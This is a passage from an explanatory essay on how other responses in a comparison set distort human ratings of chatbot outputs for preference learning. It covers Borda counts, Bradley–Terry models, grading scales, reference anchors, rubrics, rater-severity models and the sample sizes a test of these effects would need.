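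Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only for the chosen way of measuring distance, so someone has to decide which responses count as similar. A program might treat two medical answers that differ by the word "not" as close, even though they could mean opposite things to a patient. Halpern and colleagues also say that exact copies don't affect maximal lotteries, but that a near-copy can change them however close it is to the original.

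### What an order leaves out

In the opening example of explanations of a blue sky, raters 1 and 2 preferred A to B by five points each, and rater 3 preferred B to A by seventy. Majority voting chooses A. A Borda count without C also chooses A, by 2 points to 1. When C is included, A and B tie at four points each, because rater 3 ranks C between them. Neither majority voting nor the Borda count takes into account how many points separated A and B in each rater's scores.

 

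Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with higher stakes. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on the preferences of its customers, most of whom are well off. These well-off customers slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps most users a little but badly harms those who need the grant. Average scores could have favoured mentioning the grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

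The problem also arises between prompts. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that alignment needs *cardinal* feedback, which records strength of preference. Its proof uses two chatbots that differ on only two prompts. Suppose the first gives better medical advice and the second writes a better limerick. Two groups can agree on both judgements but disagree about which prompt matters more, and so want different chatbots. Their rankings of the responses to each prompt are identical, so any method that uses only rankings must choose the same chatbot for both groups and disappoint one of them.

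Scores could distinguish the two groups, but only if a ten-point gap means as much on a limerick as on medical advice. A rater who stretches each prompt's scores to fill the scale would remove the information needed to tell the groups apart.

Halpern and colleagues describe results by Gölz and colleagues for raters whose rewards run from 0 to 1, where η measures how reliably they choose the response they like more. When η is large, the best response can be worth at least about η times as much to the average rater as the one Bradley–Terry selects. With one comparison per rater, no method can guarantee a ratio below about η/2, and maximal lotteries achieve about that ratio. More reliable raters make the worst case worse because someone who always picks the response they prefer gives the same answer whether they prefer it slightly or strongly.

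One comparison per rater can't distinguish a population that finds two responses equally good from one divided between strong supporters and strong opponents. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to tell them apart. The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strong the preference is.

### When scores and choices disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected scores from 1 to 7 and pairwise choices for the same chatbot responses. They converted the scores into preferences and compared them with the direct choices on 500 pairs. The two disagreed on 59.4% of the pairs.

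| | Share of the 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Scores and choices agree | 40.6% |
| One gives a tie and the other a winner | about 45% |
| They give opposite winners | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreements involve a tie, which is unsurprising on a seven-point scale. But when both methods produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

Some of the mismatch between scores and choices may come from disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues collected the two kinds of feedback independently, and at least one of their examples mentions the ranking annotators separately. When they compared one person's choices with the majority of three others, people agreed 62.7% of the time, with half an agreement counted when one side chose a tie and the other a winner. By the same measure, the scores and choices in the table agree about 63% of the time, which is about as often as people using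 the same method agreed with each other.

GPT-3.5-Turbo gave both scores and pairwise choices for 42,000 pairs of responses. The two disagreed on 58% of pairs, including 8.9% where it chose the response it scored lower. NVIDIA's annotators for HelpSteer2 were much more consistent, but they had scored both responses just before comparing them.

Whether people score responses or choose between them can also affect which chatbot seems better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses from the same chatbot. When people chose between responses, the reward model trained on choices improved the chatbot's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on scores improved it by 5.3. When people scored responses, the model trained on choices improved the win rate by 4.3 points, and the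 one trained on scores improved it by 5.

Pairwise choices may not express firm opinions either. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot responses and then explain their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. People missed 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the rejected response, which called Lucifer a planet.

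Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. The 91% is weaker evidence of unstable preferences than it appears, because the page showed the swapped response alone and participants may have forgotten which text they had chosen. Some of their explanations still matched their original choice. Wu didn't ask them to choose again, which would have tested stability directly. Nobody saw a third response, either.

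Wu also reversed some of the labels in HH-RLHF to see how unstable choices would affect training. Reversing 10% at random lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer might not notice. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest differences in reward did far more damage than reversing the 30% with the largest. A third response can also reverse the order of close pairs most easily.

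### What each method needs in order to ignore a third response

For C not to affect the order of A and B, all four methods in the table require that C not change any rater's opinion of A or B. The table lists what else each method requires.

| Method | Further conditions | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | Every rater scores A and B, and C either leaves stretches alone or changes them all by the same factor | A point must mean the same on everyone's ballot |
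| Score normalised from 0 to 1 | C lies within every rater's range | Every rater's range counts equally, however narrow |
| Borda or Bradley–Terry, with all pairs equally common | Raters who place C between A and B are equally divided over which is better, or one set of strengths fits every pair | The result depends on which responses and pairs the project chose |
| Head-to-head majority | None for the pair itself, but an overall winner must beat every other response | Strength of preference is lost, and majorities can run in a circle |

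The conditions for the first three are sufficient but not always necessary, because a large enough lead can survive a change that would reverse a close result.

Head-to-head majority has the weakest conditions, but it needs many direct comparisons of A and B. PRISM has about 200 judgements for each pair of models, which gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points on a win rate, so a 53–47 result could easily be due to chance. In reward-model training, a pair of responses may get only one judgement. Bradley–Terry makes up for missing comparisons by using each response's results against others, so C can affect the order of A and B.

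## Ways to keep ratings comparable across comparison sets

Rankings don't record how strongly a rater prefers one response to another. A project that needs this information has to collect scores or grades, and then either keep raters' scales steady or correct for shifts in them. The table lists five ways to do this, using "companions" to mean the other responses in a comparison set.

| Remedy | What it can correct | What it requires |
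|---|---|---|
| Common verbal grades | Shift and stretch | Words that keep their meaning from set to set |
| Reference responses in every set | Shift and stretch | Steady opinions of the references |
| Written criteria | Shift and stretch | Criteria that don't depend on the responses sampled |
| Statistical models of raters | Strictness, and sometimes uneven companions | Responses that several raters or sets share |
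| Ranking preferences by strength within one rater's work | Differences in how raters express strength | A signal that tracks strength for each rater |

### Common verbal grades

In *Election by Majority Judgment*, Balinski and Laraki (2011) defend a voting system they designed. Each voter gives every candidate a verbal grade, and the candidate with the highest median grade wins. They call the grades absolute, meaning that a voter's grade for a candidate depends only on that candidate, so it stays the same when others enter or withdraw.

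Their argument separates merit from satisfaction. In 2002, many left-wing French voters detested Jacques Chirac but were delighted to see him crush the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen. Their satisfaction with his victory depended on his opponent, but they could call him an "acceptable" president whether he faced Le Pen or a Socialist. On this view, nobody has to compare one person's utility with another's. Voters only have to understand the words in the same way, as diving judges do with an 8.5. The median suits such grades because it uses only their order.

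Balinski and Laraki tried the system in three voting precincts of Orsay, near Paris, during the 2007 presidential election. After voting officially, people graded all twelve candidates as Excellent, Very Good, Good, Acceptable, Poor or "to Reject", and 1,733 of them handed in valid ballots. Voters in the three precincts used the grades in almost the same proportions. The average ballot had 0.7 Excellents in every precinct, and 4.3 to 4.8 rejections depending on the precinct.

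Balinski and Laraki take this as evidence of a common language. But everyone graded the same twelve candidates, so the experiment couldn't show whether grades stay the same when the list changes. As in the 2016 American experiment, matching proportions could also come from voters who graded on a curve. Better evidence is that only 52% of voters graded any candidate Excellent, so the rest weren't simply giving the top grade to the best candidate available.

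The ballot question may have helped keep ratings comparable, since it asked what kind of president each candidate would make. In a March 2007 poll that Balinski and Laraki cite, 60% of respondents thought François Bayrou would be a good president, but only 33% wanted him to win. For Nicolas Sarkozy, the figures were 59% and 29%. A chatbot project could similarly ask whether a response would serve the user well, rather than how much the rater wants it to win, which invites comparison with the other responses.

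Morreau objects in *Grading in Groups* that people draw the lines between grades in different places, and may move them from case to case. In his example, Mr Easy and Ms Measly each mark one test. Mr Easy gives a B for scores as low as 60%, while Ms Measly requires 85% for a B and may give a D for 65%.

| | Easy's test | Measly's test | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 63%, B | 88%, B | 75.5% |
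| Jill | 89%, B | 64%, D | 76.5% |

In one example, Jack has better grades than Jill but a lower average. Morreau proves that if an analyst knows nothing about where people set the boundaries between grades, grades carry no more information than rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies again. If the analyst knows that everyone sets the same boundaries, grades can work. Defining the grades helps only up to a point, because the definitions usually contain words that people can also interpret differently. A British research council, for example, defines one of its grades as "a very good proposal" without specifying what counts as very good.

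In *Do Grades Have Absolute Meaning?*, Delemazure, Brunetti and colleagues (2026) had 1,955 people grade French presidential candidates on verbal scales with different numbers of grades. The choice of scale significantly changed the distribution of grades, and they conclude that the words have no absolute meaning. Some change was unavoidable, since a voter whose preferred word is missing has to pick another. The experiment also varied the scale rather than the list of candidates. A project that keeps the same words throughout avoids this effect, but the result makes it harder to believe that each word has a fixed standard.

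Morreau thinks common grades are realistic for juries and expert panels, which can study model examples, discuss hard cases and hold calibration meetings. He doubts that voters in a large, diverse country could do the same, and officials can't correct ballots after an election. Paid chatbot raters are more like a panel, because a project can train them beforehand and adjust their scores afterwards.

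Raters may not need identical standards, provided that each applies their own consistently. Suppose four raters pass or fail responses worth 60 and 70. If all four set the passing mark at 50, both responses get four passes. If they set it at 45, 55, 65 and 75, the better response gets three passes and the other gets two. Morreau's *Supergrading* describes this kind of diversity as an advantage because it lets a group separate more items. In *How common standards can diminish collective intelligence*, Morreau and Lyon (2016) used computer simulations of groups of physicians to argue that common standards can make a group less accurate.

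That advantage depends on each rater judging both items, or on chance spreading strict and lenient raters evenly. *Grading and Ranking Large number of candidates* (2023) gives the example of LaPrimaire.org, a French online primary that randomly chose which candidates each voter would grade. Random assignment makes it unlikely that any candidate gets mostly strict graders, but a grader can still change their standard after seeing an outstanding candidate.

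### Reference responses and vignettes

A project can also measure where raters draw the lines between scores. The international standard for MUSHRA listening tests, ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), calls for hiding a copy of the original recording among the samples, along with the anchors. In an example from AudioLabs Erlangen's *Audio Content and Subjective Evaluation*, eight listeners gave the hidden original an average score of about 100, the better anchor about 50 and the worse one about 25.

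Researchers can also use the hidden original to identify careless listeners. *Sines, Transient, Noise Neural Modeling of Piano Notes* (2024) describes a rule that excludes anyone who scores the original below 90 in more than 15% of trials.

A chatbot project could include one poor and one good reference response in every set, with agreed values of 20 and 80. In this invented example, one rater scores both references alongside responses A and B in two sets whose other responses differ.

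| | Agreed value | Score in set 1 | Score in set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor reference | 20 | 35 | 10 |
| Good reference | 80 | 65 | 85 |
| A | | 55 | 60 |
| B | | 51 | 50 |

In set 1, the references are 30 points apart instead of 60, so the stretch is 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5. The shift is 35 − 0.5 × 20 = 25. Subtracting 25 from each score and dividing by 0.5 puts A at 60 and B at 52. In set 2, the stretch is 75 ÷ 60 = 1.25 and the shift is 10 − 1.25 × 20 = −15, so the corrected scores are again 60 and 52. A's lead was four points in set 1 and ten in set 2, but it is eight points in both after the correction.

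Normalising to a 0–1 range measures every score against the best and worst responses in the set. The reference correction always uses the same two responses, so a third response can't affect the corrected gap by shifting or stretching the scale. This holds even if raters disagree about the references. For example, if another rater uses an absolute scale but gives the poor reference a 40, the correction turns an eight-point gap between A and B into 12 points. That gives this rater too much influence, but the gap stays at 12 points whatever else is in the set.

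The correction is only as accurate as the reference scores. If a careless score puts the references 36 points apart in set 1 instead of 30, every corrected gap shrinks by a sixth. More references would reduce the error but give raters more to read. Raters could instead score the references once a week, which would show how they usually use the scale but not how a particular set changed the way they used it.

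Two references aren't enough to show whether the scale is nonlinear, and a third of middling quality may mislead. *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025) describes a group of listeners new to MUSHRA who gave the middle anchor unduly low scores, close to those of the worst anchor. Changing the training strongly affected another inexperienced group. The researchers suspect the cause is the standard instructions, which mention the anchor by name. Chatbot raters might likewise mark a response down because they recognise it as the deliberately bad one.

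Ratings may also differ nonlinearly when a project merges datasets that use different scales. Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues compared four numerical scales during the 2012 French presidential election, the shortest from 0 to 1 and the longest from 0 to 20. The results were not linearly equivalent, so shifting and stretching one scale's results wouldn't convert them into another's.

References at the extremes keep the range steady, but adding other responses can still change the ranks. For example, if a rater follows range–frequency theory with equal weight on range and rank, and the references are worth 0 and 100, responses worth 60 and 50 score about 22 points apart. Adding a response worth 55 widens that gap to 30 points. The references still score 0 and 100, so a correction based on their scores changes nothing. This agrees with the older listening experiment that Cooper and Yamagishi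 summarise, where fixed anchors didn't keep scores steady.

The references can also affect how people rate the responses being tested. In *Rethinking MUSHRA*, high-quality anchors biased listeners against other systems, apparently because an anchor close to the original left little reason to rate anything else highly. Low-quality anchors seemed to have no effect. The researchers see merit in leaving out all anchors, which also saves money.

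Lechler and Balić's codec tests show that references can bring separate ratings close to side-by-side ones. When they used the poorer anchor and rescaled the scores, three codecs scored within 1.4 points (out of 100) of their side-by-side results. Only Stablecodec differed by more, and collecting more responses for the side-by-side test didn't remove the discrepancy.

Writing the references may be the main difficulty for chatbots. An audio engineer can make an anchor by filtering out a recording's high frequencies, though this fails for piano notes, which have little energy at those frequencies. A chatbot project would need new references for every prompt. Someone would also have to match their quality across different kinds of prompts, for example by deciding that a poor medical answer and a poor limerick both deserve 20.

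Survey researchers face a similar problem when people in different countries rate their own lives. Morreau mentions their solution, *anchoring vignettes*, which Gary King and colleagues proposed in 2004. Respondents also rate short descriptions of fictional people on the scale they use for themselves. Since everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in those ratings suggest that respondents use the scale differently. In one comparison, respondents in China reported more say in government than respondents in Mexico, but correcting for the vignettes reversed the order. The method assumes that people understand the descriptions alike and judge fictional people by the standard they apply to themselves.

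An analyst can use vignettes without assuming a linear scale by recording only whether each answer is rated below, level with, between or above them. The result then stays the same under any change of scale that preserves the order of the ratings. But this method loses most of the information about how much better one answer is than another. In the example above, A and B would tie because both fall between the vignettes.

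### Written criteria

A rubric lists requirements in advance and gives points for each one a response meets. For the question about the blue sky, a rubric might give three points for explaining that air scatters blue light more than red, two for using words a ten-year-old knows, and one for an everyday comparison. The rater no longer chooses a number, so there is no personal shift or stretch to correct. Other responses can affect the score only by changing whether the rater thinks the response being scored meets a requirement.

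The other responses shown can still affect a rubric score when a requirement is vague. After reading three dense explanations, a rater may accept a fairly difficult one as suitable for a child. A requirement such as "Contains no word longer than three syllables" would be judged more consistently, but it measures something less useful. Rubric scores also omit qualities that the rubric's writers left out, such as charm.

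The translation experiment by Zouhar and colleagues offers indirect evidence that written descriptions on a rating scale may keep each rater's scores steady from one comparison set to another. Its scale had such descriptions, and a translation's score barely changed when stronger translations were shown beside it. Even with the descriptions, professionals disagreed widely about the same translation. The experiment had no group without the descriptions, so we can't tell how much they contributed.

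To test whether a rubric keeps the other responses shown from affecting a rating, a project would have to vary those responses. High agreement among raters isn't enough, because if they all see the same terrible third response, they may all rate the other two more generously and still agree perfectly.

A rubric can also make scores depend on the comparison set if its criteria come from comparing the responses in that set. Suppose a team writes criteria by noting what makes one of two responses, A and B, better than the other. Both seem correct, so the team leaves physics out of the rubric. The rubric gives two points for simple words, which only A uses, and one for an everyday comparison, which only B makes, so A wins 2 to 1.

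Response C then attributes the blue sky to reflections from the sea, so the team adds three points for explaining scattering. B explains it, but A says only that the colour comes from the air. B now beats A by 4 to 2, which makes C a spoiler even though every rater applied every criterion in the same way.

The new rubric may well be better, since C drew attention to something that matters, but its scores aren't comparable with those from the old one. A team can avoid mixing the two by settling the criteria before it samples the responses, or by rescoring every response after each revision.

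### Linking raters through shared responses

An analyst can estimate how strict each rater is instead of standardising raters. The simplest model treats a score as the response's quality minus the rater's strictness, plus random error, and estimates quality and strictness together for all responses and raters.

Suppose rater 1 gives A 70 and B 60, while rater 2 gives B 50 and C 65. Judging by B, which both raters scored, rater 2 is ten points stricter, so rater 1 would have given C 75, and C ranks first. If rater 2 had scored C and D instead, the raters would have had no response in common, and the analyst couldn't tell whether low scores came from a strict rater or weak responses. Knowles identified this problem in WMT's batches.

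When raters give grades instead of points, the analyst can use a *many-facet Rasch model*:

log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = qⱼ − sᵢ − tₖ.

P(k) is the probability that rater i gives response j grade k, and P(k − 1) is the probability of the grade just below. The response's quality is qⱼ, the rater's severity is sᵢ, and tₖ is the difficulty of reaching grade k. The steps between grades can differ in size, whereas adding up grade numbers treats them as equal. The model assumes that each rater is equally severe on all responses.

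To compare the severity of all raters, every rater must be linked to every other through a chain of shared responses, and the estimates are poor when a link rests on only a few responses. If random error has a standard deviation of 10 points per score, one shared response estimates the difference between two raters' severities with a typical error of 14 points. Twenty-five shared responses reduce this to about 3 points.

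Adjusting only for severity may not be enough. In *ODAQ* (2024), an open dataset of audio quality, listeners at a US laboratory gave the low-quality anchors about 6 to 12 points more than listeners at a German one, but the two groups differed less on better recordings. Subtracting 9 points from every US score would roughly align the anchors but lower the scores of the best recordings too much. The model also has to account for how widely each group spreads its scores, which it can estimate only if the groups rate some of the same responses and those responses clearly differ in quality.

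A statistical model with a single severity value per rater captures how strict that rater usually is, but not a shift in strictness caused by one outstanding response. To estimate that shift, the model needs a separate severity value for each comparison set, and some responses must appear in more than one set. Projects such as PRISM generate new responses for each participant, so few responses recur. An analyst could instead link the sets through the language models that wrote the responses, but would have to assume that each language model performs equally well in every set. Assigning language models to sets at random makes that assumption reasonable on average.

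Like normalisation, the model also can't tell a strict rater from one whom the chatbots serve badly.

### Ranking preferences by strength

Some projects ask raters to choose between two responses and also record an indicator of preference strength, such as a label ("slight" or "clear") or the time taken to choose. Like scores, these indicators mean different things for different raters. A three-second choice may reflect a firm preference in a slow reader and a hesitant one in a fast reader.

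*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares signals of preference strength, such as response times, only within groups where they should mean much the same thing, for example among one annotator's choices. In each group, the method ranks the comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest. It then trains a reward model to give larger reward gaps to the comparisons higher in the ranking. Grouping by annotator keeps differences in speed between annotators from affecting the rankings.

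Suppose an annotator has a strong preference in one comparison and a mild one in another, and the reward model currently gives them gaps of 1.7 and 0.5. The method adds a dummy comparison with a gap of 0 at the bottom of the ranking. It then calculates the probability of the annotator's ranking as

e^1.7 / (e^1.7 + e^0.5 + 1) × e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.42.

If the two gaps were swapped, the probability would be 0.17. Training raises this probability, which pushes the reward model towards larger gaps for stronger preferences. Including the dummy trains the model to score the winning response higher, because scoring the loser higher would make the gap negative and place the comparison below the dummy.

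The method uses the order of the differences between responses. In Mellers and Birnbaum's dot experiment, this order stayed largely the same when the other squares changed.

In simulations with annotators of different speeds, Kaufmann and colleagues' method matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data. They then used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of chatbot responses. The table shows the method's gain over Bradley–Terry on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

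| Signal of strength | Compared within each annotator? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Yes | Performed poorly |
| "Slight" or "clear" label | Yes | +0.6 percentage points, not statistically significant |
| Agreement among the four annotators | No | +3.0 percentage points |

Response times may have failed as a measure of preference strength because annotators also had to fill in categories and justifications. The only clear gain came from agreement, which didn't need separate groups, so the experiment supports learning from preference strength more than using separate groups to correct for differences between raters. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of strength, since four people can all have the same slight preference.

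The method would not automatically remove the effect of the other responses shown. If a third response changes how strongly a rater seems to prefer A to B, the analyst would have to rank comparisons within each set as well as within each rater. A set of two responses contains only one comparison, and with one comparison per group the method is identical to Bradley–Terry.

### A direct test

A project can test whether it needs any of these remedies by randomly assigning raters to three groups. One group scores only responses A and B, another scores them with a weak third response, and the last scores them with a strong third response. The texts of A and B stay the same, and their positions on the screen vary at random.

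For each rater, the analyst subtracts B's score from A's, which removes any shift that affects both scores equally, and then compares the average gap between groups. The average gap equals A's mean score minus B's, so if its sign differs between groups, the order by mean score has reversed.

In a precedent from politics, Loepp (2020), in *Who Else Is Running?*, had American voters evaluate candidates either alone or against a challenger. Under certain circumstances, both Republicans and Democrats changed their evaluations of party candidates when others were present. A test for spoilers would also have to measure how the gap between two candidates' ratings changes when a third appears.

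The number of raters depends on how much their gaps vary. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a five-point change between two groups takes

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 5² = 392

raters in each group. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size.

| Change in the average gap | Raters per group |
|---|---|
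| 10 points | 98 |
| 5 points | 392 |
| 2 points | 2,450 |
| 1 point | 9,800 |

Three groups of 392 make 1,176 raters. Comparing every group with every other while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% takes about 520 raters per group.

Proving a reversal takes more data than detecting a change. Suppose A truly leads by two points without the weak response and trails by three with it. A study with 392 raters per group would probably detect the five-point change, but it would often leave unclear whether A led without the weak response. With the same standard deviation, establishing that two-point lead takes about 1,225 raters who don't see the weak response.

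Comparing the group that sees a weak third response with the group that sees a strong one is the best way to test whether that response's quality affects ratings, because both groups read three responses. A difference from the group that sees only two could come from the extra reading rather than the third response's quality.

The third response should also contain nothing that helps raters judge A or B, such as a date that exposes an error in one of them. As a further check, raters could choose directly between A and B after scoring them. If the average gap between their scores changes from group to group but the share of raters choosing A does not, the more likely explanation is that the groups used the rating scale differently.

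One pair of responses can't represent a whole dataset, so a project should repeat the test with many pairs, including closely matched ones and ones that raters disagree about. The project needs fewer raters if each one judges several prompts under different conditions, but the analysis must then account for the tendency of one person's scores to resemble each other.

The same design can test a remedy. In each group, half of the raters would use the ordinary scale, and the other half would use verbal grades converted to points, reference responses or a rubric. If the remedy works, the third response should change the gap less among the raters who use it. Because this test compares two changes instead of two averages, detecting a five-point difference between the changes takes twice as many raters, about 784 for each combination of companion and scale.
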